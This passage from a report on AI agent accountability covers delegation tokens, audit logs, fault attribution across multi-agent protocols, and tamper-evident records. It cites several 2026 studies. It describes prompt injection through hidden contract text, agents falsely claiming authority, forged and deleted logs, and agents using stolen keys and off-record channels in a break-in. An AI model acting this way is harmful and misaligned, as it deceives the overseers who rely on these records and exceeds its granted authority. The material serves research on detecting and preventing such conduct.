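*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests issuing a new token for each delegation and letting every agent on the path add restrictions to it. Desk-03 could then let a sub-agent read one contract without also giving it access to the salary file. This works well when authority passes down a single chain of agents.

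Work shared between delegations is harder to represent. Suppose a sub-agent reads a price list once and uses it for two delegations. The relation *R* can assign that event to both, but a CIM entry has only one delegation identifier, and each delegation has at most one parent. The company could log the event twice or create a joint delegation, but either choice would affect later counts of what each task accessed.

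Withdrawing authority raises the same difficulty. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that represents delegations as a network. When someone withdraws one grant, a shared agent keeps its access if another independent path still authorises it. Such a system needs up-to-date information about every path, which is hard to maintain when the paths cross several companies.

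### Intent, fault and the real owner

Even a log that meets all the requirements records only the authority under which an agent acted. If hidden text in a supplier's contract had caused desk-03 to open the salary file, CIM would correctly place that event under the supplier task. The record would not show whether Okafor wanted the file opened, or that the hidden text caused desk-03 to open it.

The log can be used to find events that deserve a closer look. If a task starts with contracts and moves on to salaries without new approval, software can flag the new kind of resource without reading the files. The change might be an attack, a mistake by the agent or a sensible step that nobody foresaw. Deciding who was at fault would require knowing the wording of Okafor's request, the limits her company had set and what the supplier had put in the contract.

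Signatures do not prove intent either. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that a key holder signed something from proof that a person understood and intended a particular result. Cryptography can prove the signing, but proving understanding and intent remains an open problem because a model's unpredictable reasoning comes between the person's request and the agent's action.

The user's name in a CIM entry is only as reliable as the account behind it. The gateway can check that a request came from Okafor's account, but it can't check whether she still works at Harrow Tiles, whether anyone else has her password, or whether she ever agreed to be responsible for desk-03.

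## Tests and prototypes: what an added binding restores

The test of the logging gateway could only produce a perfect score. It is more informative to give one investigator two sets of records of the same incident, with and without extra links between events, and compare the answers. Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agent-Canary-Mas* for groups of agents that worked together on business tasks. Their investigator, a language model, scored 29.7% at identifying the agent at fault from the protocols' own records, and 95.5% once the links were added.

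### Two sets of records for the same harm

The team wrote 975 pairs of tasks in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel. Both tasks in a pair had the same goal, agents, tools and starting data, but in one of them a single participant misused something it legitimately controlled, such as its own profile.

In one finance task, a supplier had asked to be paid into a new bank account, but nobody had authorised the change yet. A participant called Harbor Supplier Services normally handled suppliers' correspondence. In the harmful version, its profile described it as the service that confirms account changes, so the coordinating agent asked it about this one. Harbor replied that the new account was verified and authorised. The payment agent followed its usual rule and marked the change as ready. Harbor's identity was valid throughout, but it had no authority over that record.

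For each run that ended in harm, the model read the records and listed the agents it held responsible. The score combines precision (*P*), the share of listed agents that were at fault, with recall (*R*), the share of agents at fault that the model listed:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If one agent was at fault and the model listed it together with an innocent one, *P* is 1/2 and *R* is 1, so the score is 2/3. A list of only innocent agents scores zero, as does a run with no trace to read.

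The averages cover 15 cases, which combine three protocols with five kinds of misuse. The five kinds are false claims to a role, overstated capabilities, messages sent to the wrong place, remote claims that other agents treated as authoritative, and the reuse of items that were out of date or belonged to another task. Only the records differed within each comparison. The run, the model, its instructions and the format of its answer stayed the same, and the model never saw the correct answers.

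| Protocol | Score with the protocol's own records | Score with added links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A2A | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| ANP | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| BCS | 69.0% | 92.6% |
| Average | 29.7% | 95.5% |

ANP (Agent Network Protocol) lets agents find and authenticate one another without a central operator. Its records showed which agent had authenticated but not which agent then relied on the reply. BCS (Bot Coordination Service) comes from Ant Group, where several of the researchers work, and uses one server to register agents and route their messages. Most activity passes through that server, which explains the higher starting score.

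BCS still scored only 11.1% on false claims to a role, compared with at least 80% on each of the other four kinds of misuse. It recorded that an agent had joined a session, but not whether anyone had authorised it for the role it took. Linking the agent to that authorisation raised the score to 88.9%. The agents' identities were already complete, so the improvement came from connecting an identity with authority for a particular task.

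Other links connected messages to their effects. In a task involving a $50,000 transfer, one agent suggested an unauthorised address for the compliance check, the coordinator used it, and the payment's status changed from "pending review" to "approved". A2A's own records contained the messages and the approval. The added links showed who had proposed the address, who had adopted it, and that the reply from that address had led to the approval.

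This is good evidence that such links help, but 95.5% is probably higher than an investigator would achieve in practice. The same team designed the misuse and chose the added fields, so the fields suit the misuse well. For A2A, the team added ten groups of fields together, so the result doesn't show which a company should add first. One platform ran all the agents and kept all the records, whereas Hugging Face and OpenAI each had only part of the evidence about their incident. Every scored run had a culprit, so the test can't show how often fuller records would lead a model to blame someone for an accident.

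Information about authority can also prevent harm. In the finance tasks, Liu and colleagues added a guard that checked whether a message's sender had authority for the way another agent was about to use it. Without the guard, 86.1% of the attempts succeeded at the first step, and 65.5% of those went on to change the outcome of the task. The guard reduced these figures to 53.8% and 31.2%. It also hindered legitimate work, as the share of task pairs that ran to completion fell from about 99.8% to 95.1%.

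### Counting complete chains

An investigator may need more than the name of the agent at fault. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define "attribution completeness" as the share of relevant actions for which the record gives the entire chain of responsibility, from the program that acted back to the person who started the work:

*AC* = (relevant actions with a complete chain) / (all relevant actions)

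Suppose Okafor asks pay-01 to settle a foreign invoice. The agent reads the invoice, gets a currency agent called fx-07 to convert the amount, pays the supplier, and gets a bookkeeping agent called books-04 to record the payment.

| Action | True chain | Chain in the record | Links found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the invoice | pay-01, Okafor | pay-01, Okafor | 2 of 2 |
| Convert the amount | fx-07, pay-01, Okafor | fx-07 | 1 of 3 |
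| Pay the supplier | pay-01, Okafor | pay-01, Okafor | 2 of 2 |
| Record the payment | books-04, pay-01, Okafor | books-04, pay-01 | 2 of 3 |

Two of the four chains are complete, so attribution completeness is 2/4, or 50%. The average depth of the recovered chains is (2 + 1 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1.75 links, out of a possible 2.5. If Harrow Tiles changed the conversion entry to show that pay-01 requested the conversion, the average depth would rise to 2, but completeness would stay at 50% because that chain would still not reach Okafor. A delegation identifier linking both incomplete entries to her would raise completeness to 100%.

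The measure counts a recovered chain only up to the first missing name. If the conversion entry listed fx-07 and Okafor but omitted pay-01, it would still count as one link, even though the company would know whom to ask. Calculating the score also requires knowing the true chains, which is easy in a test but usually impossible in an investigation. The score can be perfect even if every chain ends with an employee who has left the company.

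Nian and colleagues tested parts of the problem with three tools of their own, using different measures for each, but did not calculate attribution completeness for any working system. One tool, Aegis, pauses every tool call, checks it against the company's rules, and writes a signed record. It blocked all 48 attacks that the team had selected and wrongly blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Its records identified the program that acted and the session, but only part of the chain back to a person. The test therefore supports the claim that signed logs add little overhead more strongly than the claim that they restore attribution.

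Another tool tries to attribute text after the logs are gone. While each agent writes, the tool slightly biases its choice of words in a pattern that only someone with the key can detect. In groups of four to six agents, it assigned 82–87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 21.5–24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for competing methods. The tool may help when an agent's report has passed through several companies and lost its history, but it can't recover a missing permission or identify an owner.

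### Forged and deleted records

All these methods depend on records that someone with a reason to avoid blame might alter. *Audita*, by Du and Chen (2026), combines protected records with a method for assigning responsibility. It works in five steps:

1. Each agent signs its messages. A message also cites the earlier messages it responds to and states the effect it is meant to have.
2. A recorder seals the messages in batches, so that later changes are detectable.
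3. After an incident, the software sorts messages into verified ones, suspect ones that fail a check, and missing ones that other records refer to.
4. It sets aside any command whose effect never reached the harmful outcome.
5. It runs the incident again without particular commands, to find out whether the harm would still have happened.

The result is a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1, calculated as 1/(|*X*| + |*W*|). *X* is a smallest set of commands whose removal prevents the harm, and *W* is the set of other events that the software has to hold fixed for this to work. Suppose pay-01 and credit-02 each order the same wrong payment, and either order would have been enough. Removing only one order would not prevent the payment, so a method that looks for one indispensable command would find neither agent responsible. Here, *X* contains both orders and *W* is empty, so each agent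 gets a degree of 1/2.

An agent is found culpable only if it caused harm and broke a duty that somebody had registered for it beforehand. The second condition matters for the guarantees, which Du and Chen prove and then test in simulation.

| Attack on the record | What it can do to the verdict | Simulated result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forge messages without a valid key | Nothing, because forged messages fail verification | No change to the verdict; with unsigned records, the same forgeries framed an innocent party in all 450 tests |
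| Delete verified messages | Widen the range of possible responsibility, with a list of what is missing and who wrote it | The range contained the true value in all 450 tests |
| Misbehave with a valid key | Make an agent that follows its rules a real cause of the harm, but not a culpable one | The victim was a cause in all 600 incidents and culpable in none |

An insider can carry out the last attack with a simple policy, such as sending a harmful command only when pay-01 has filed its routine report. The report is then a real cause of the harm, and improving the log cannot change that. Audita would list pay-01 as involved but not culpable, since filing a report breaks no duty.

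The guarantees hold only if investigators can rerun the system exactly, agents influence one another only through the recorded channel, and nobody steals a key. The Hugging Face break-in violated the last condition, because OpenAI's agents used other people's keys. Signatures made with stolen keys would be valid and would identify the keys' rightful holders as the signers. The agents also improvised a message board, the kind of channel investigators might fail to record. When Du and Chen moved 31% of coordination off the record in a simulation, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, although the software didn't shift it onto anyone else.

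Audita's advantage over other methods depends heavily on being able to repeat the incident. In one experiment, where groups of agents solved school mathematics problems, Audita's version for everyday use had an error of 0.159 in assigning responsibility, compared with 0.223 for the best competing method and 0.589 for a language model that judged the transcripts. But on 184 existing transcripts that nobody could run again, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3–51.1% for language-model judges. Harrow Tiles would usually be in this weaker position, since it cannot repeat a morning's payments with the same suppliers and hosted model.

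Audita also made no errors on a benchmark of simulated robot accidents. That score is less impressive because the benchmark's correct answers come from rerunning each incident with commands removed, which is also how Audita checks its conclusions. The software evidently works as designed, but a court or an insurer might not agree with its definition of responsibility. Du and Chen offer its verdicts only as an input to human and legal judgement.

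### How four designs add a binding

Companies also need a way to create the missing links. OAuth token exchange and the authenticated delegation proposed by South and colleagues (2025) create them with tokens. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a signed identity card for each agent, and *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a file that lists what an agent may do.

| Design | Identity | Permissions | Owner | Endpoint | Status |
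| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OAuth token exchange | The agent, if the token includes it | The token's scope | The user, who may not be the owner | None | Published standard, in use |
| Authenticated delegation | The agent | Limits set by the user | The user who delegates | None | Proposed |
| InterSAGE | The agent, its developer and its code | A signed maximum | The operator | In a separate signed record | Proposed |
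| AgentRiskBOM | A declared name and version | Declared, without enforcement | A declared owner | Addresses of tools only | Prototype, tested on 13 agents |

Token exchange could repair the log in which a change of bank details appeared under Okafor's name although credit-02 had made it:

1. Okafor logs in and approves the task, and credit-02 receives a token for her account.
2. The agent sends this token to the authorization server, along with a second token that proves its own identity.
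3. The server checks both and issues a new token, with Okafor as the subject and credit-02 as the actor.
4. The accounting service accepts the new token and logs both names.

The second token is optional, however. Without it, the server may issue a token containing only Okafor's name, which the standard calls impersonation, and the log would be no better than before. The accounting service must also record the actor, but many logs have no field for this.

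Authenticated delegation uses one token for the user's identity, another for the agent's, and a delegation token that refers to both. The user signs the delegation token, which states what the agent may do and for how long. A bank could therefore check that Okafor had authorised this agent for this kind of payment, which an ordinary access token might not show. Nian and colleagues point out that the design covers only the moment of authorisation, and not later events such as retries, further approvals and work that the agent hands to others. South and colleagues described how to build the system on existing OAuth logins, but did not measure what it restores after an incident.

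InterSAGE adds information about where the agent came from. A developer first enrols a signing key with a central registry and signs the agent's code, along with the permissions the agent may need. The person who deploys the agent logs in through an existing account, such as Google or GitHub. On that person's machine, a protected component called the kernel creates a key for the agent and never reveals it to the agent's software. The registry then checks the developer's signature, the code, the login and the requested permissions, adds the deployment's context, such as the company and region, and signs the card. The kernel then signs a log entry for every action, and each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, which makes later edits detectable.

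When two agents meet, they may do only what both cards and the local policy allow:

*S*(session) = *S*(policy) ∩ *S*(agent A) ∩ *S*(agent B)

If pay-01's card allows reading invoices and making payments, and a supplier's agent may read invoices and send reminders, the session can include reading invoices but not making payments. A careless local policy can make this set smaller but not larger, which is an advantage over a scope that somebody can widen by mistake.

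The card identifies whoever deployed the agent, so at Harrow Tiles it would lead to the contractor instead of Okafor. Zou and colleagues also leave the operator out of their formula for the card, although they write that the registry attaches the operator's login to it. InterSAGE depends on an honest registry and an uncompromised kernel. Zou and colleagues present it as a framework and leave performance tests and deployment to later papers.

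AgentRiskBOM adapts the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, to record an agent's authority. The fields include the agent's owner, its tools and permissions, the scope of its credentials, which actions need human approval, and which events the system logs. Dutta and Moharir filled it in for 13 open-source agents, and all of them fitted the format. They then made 33 changes, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their comparison program identified every one.

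This was expected, because each change was in a field that the program compares. If Harrow Tiles edited the file to raise pay-01's limit from £5,000 to £50,000, a reviewer would see the change before it took effect, but if the bank raised the limit and nobody updated the file, the program would not detect the change. Investigators could use the file as a baseline to compare what an agent did with what its owner had declared. The file does not prove the agent's identity or restrain the agent. The 13 agents also scored poorly on the evidence they would leave behind, averaging 34.6 out of 100 for coding agents and 21.0 for agents that retrieve documents.

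### Privacy and who can unmask an owner

Anything that helps an investigator trace an agent to its owner could also help an advertiser, a stalker or an oppressive government, which is the strongest reason to leave some bindings incomplete. An owner who uses an agent to book a clinic appointment or contact a journalist may reasonably not want every service the agent visits to know who sent it.

China's planned national identity layer for agents is an attempt to keep the owner traceable but hidden. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, call the method "split-knowledge binding", because two government bodies each hold half of the link:

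1. The owner proves their identity to a service that the Ministry of Public Security runs, which includes a face check.
2. The ministry's service sends a reference number to the State Information Center, another government body. The number stands for the owner but doesn't reveal the name.
3. The owner registers the agent's public key with the Center. The Center issues a certificate that the agent belongs to a verified person.
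4. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof based on the certificate. The service checks the proof and keeps it.

The link between a person and their agent is split between the ministry, which knows only the person, and the Center, which knows only the agent. The services that the agent visits hold neither half. A thief who copied one body's database, or a single dishonest official, could not match agents with people.

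A legal authority can still identify the owner by ordering the Center to hand over the agent's reference number, then ordering the ministry to turn that number into a name. No technical control blocks an improper order. He and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that run parts of the system, acknowledge that a state able to compel both bodies can identify any owner. The system does not notify the owner. Each body may log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to check how the authorities use this power.

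The scheme therefore answers the objection about companies much better than the one about governments. He and colleagues argue that such a system is defensible only where courts effectively restrain the authorities, and they decline to judge whether China meets that condition. They also concede that a cryptographic design would resist abuse better if several parties held parts of a key and nobody could trace an owner until enough of them cooperated. The parties' independence would still be doubtful if one government appointed them all.

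The process also burdens people harmed by an agent, because they can't identify the owner themselves and have to persuade an authority to start it. Shambaugh wanted to ask somebody to switch an agent off, and a legal order is a slow way to do that. Registration is also voluntary, so that agent's operator could have avoided it. Someone determined to hide could pay another person to register. Sub-agents that share their parent's connection also share its key, so a proof identifies the group but not the member that acted.

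The paper describes a system that was complete, in internal testing and due for public launch in the third quarter of 2026. The paper contains no measurements from use.

### Assigning responsibility in advance

Some of the effort to trace a single faulty agent may be unnecessary. A company can decide in advance who must check an agent's payments, who must stop the agent and who must compensate the people it harms. If pay-01 and two other agents jointly produce a bad payment, Okafor can arrange the refund while the engineers are still working out what happened. Many organisations already treat people this way, as when a head of department answers for someone else's error.

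Du and Chen's results give this view some support. In their mathematics experiments, the agent that combined the solvers' answers had a registered duty to do so correctly. Of 145 failures that began with a single fault, 138 had two causes: the solver that made the error and the agent that failed to correct it. A search for a single cause would have missed one of them. The proportion is high because the researchers gave the combining agent this duty, but companies give reviewers similar duties.

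Assigned roles also make omissions visible. Du and Chen simulated 74 accidents in which a robot struck a worker during maintenance because nobody had issued the required halt order. Every command the agents sent was within the rules. When the duty to issue the order was recorded, Audita attributed the accidents solely to the missing order. Language models given the transcripts identified an innocent party as responsible in 67–100% of runs unless the researchers listed the party that had failed to give the order among the candidates.

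Whoever writes the duties can strongly influence findings of culpability. When Du and Chen kept the facts of an incident the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding changed in 69.8% of cases. A company could exploit this by making the contractor responsible for every wrong payment without giving the contractor the power to stop one.

Assigning roles is also easiest inside one organisation. A report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between agents governed by one organisation, agents run by several organisations under agreed rules, and agents that meet in open environments with no central authority. As an organisation's agents deal with more outsiders, it can apply fewer controls itself. Harrow Tiles can write duties for its own staff and negotiate them with its bank, but it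 cannot assign any to the unknown operator of an agent that contacts pay-01 over the web. Reid and colleagues try to identify who can act on each risk, and they accept that no existing body can act on some of them.

Assigning responsibility in advance can therefore make it less important to know which agent made the mistake, but it makes an accurate owner entry more important. Under GitHub's terms, the matplotlib agent's owner was already responsible, but Shambaugh could not find out who the owner was.

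### Why a signed record can still be false

As with agent cards, a signature on a log entry does not make the entry true, and often only someone other than the signer can check it. Suppose pay-01 signs this entry: "Paid Norden Clay £4,200 for invoice 118, on the authority of Dana Okafor." It makes or implies several claims, which different people can check.

| Claim | Who can check it | How it could be false |
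| --- | --- | --- |
| pay-01's key signed the entry | Anyone with the public key | The signature would fail |
| pay-01 itself used the key | Whoever controls the machine that holds it | Another program had a copy |
| The payment went through | The bank | The agent logged a request that the bank later refused |
| Norden Clay had sent invoice 118 | Norden Clay | The agent misread the name |
| Okafor had authorised such payments | Harrow Tiles | Her grant had expired |

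A stranger can check only the first claim. The mistaken payment to Norden Clay would pass that check, because pay-01's signature would be valid on the wrong entry too.

InterSAGE keeps the key away from the agent, which makes the key harder to copy, but the agent's software can still request signatures from the kernel. If the kernel signs whatever description the software supplies, a compromised agent can obtain a valid signature on a false account of its actions. Zou and colleagues assume that the kernel never signs without authorization, so their guarantee depends on how well a real kernel monitors the agent's actions.

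The time of signing matters too. If Harrow Tiles kept its log in an ordinary database and signed the whole file after the complaint, the signature would protect the file from that day on but, as Nian and colleagues stress, could not show whether anyone had edited the entries earlier.

A valid signer may also lack authority over the subject of its statement. Harbor Supplier Services could have signed its statement that the new bank account was authorised, and the signature would have been genuine. But the payment agent needed to check whether Harbor was the right source for that information, which a signature cannot establish.

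More signatures help when they come from parties that can check different claims. The bank could sign a receipt for the amount and the payee, and Norden Glaze could sign the invoice it had sent. An investigator who compared the two documents would find the error without trusting pay-01's account of what it had done.
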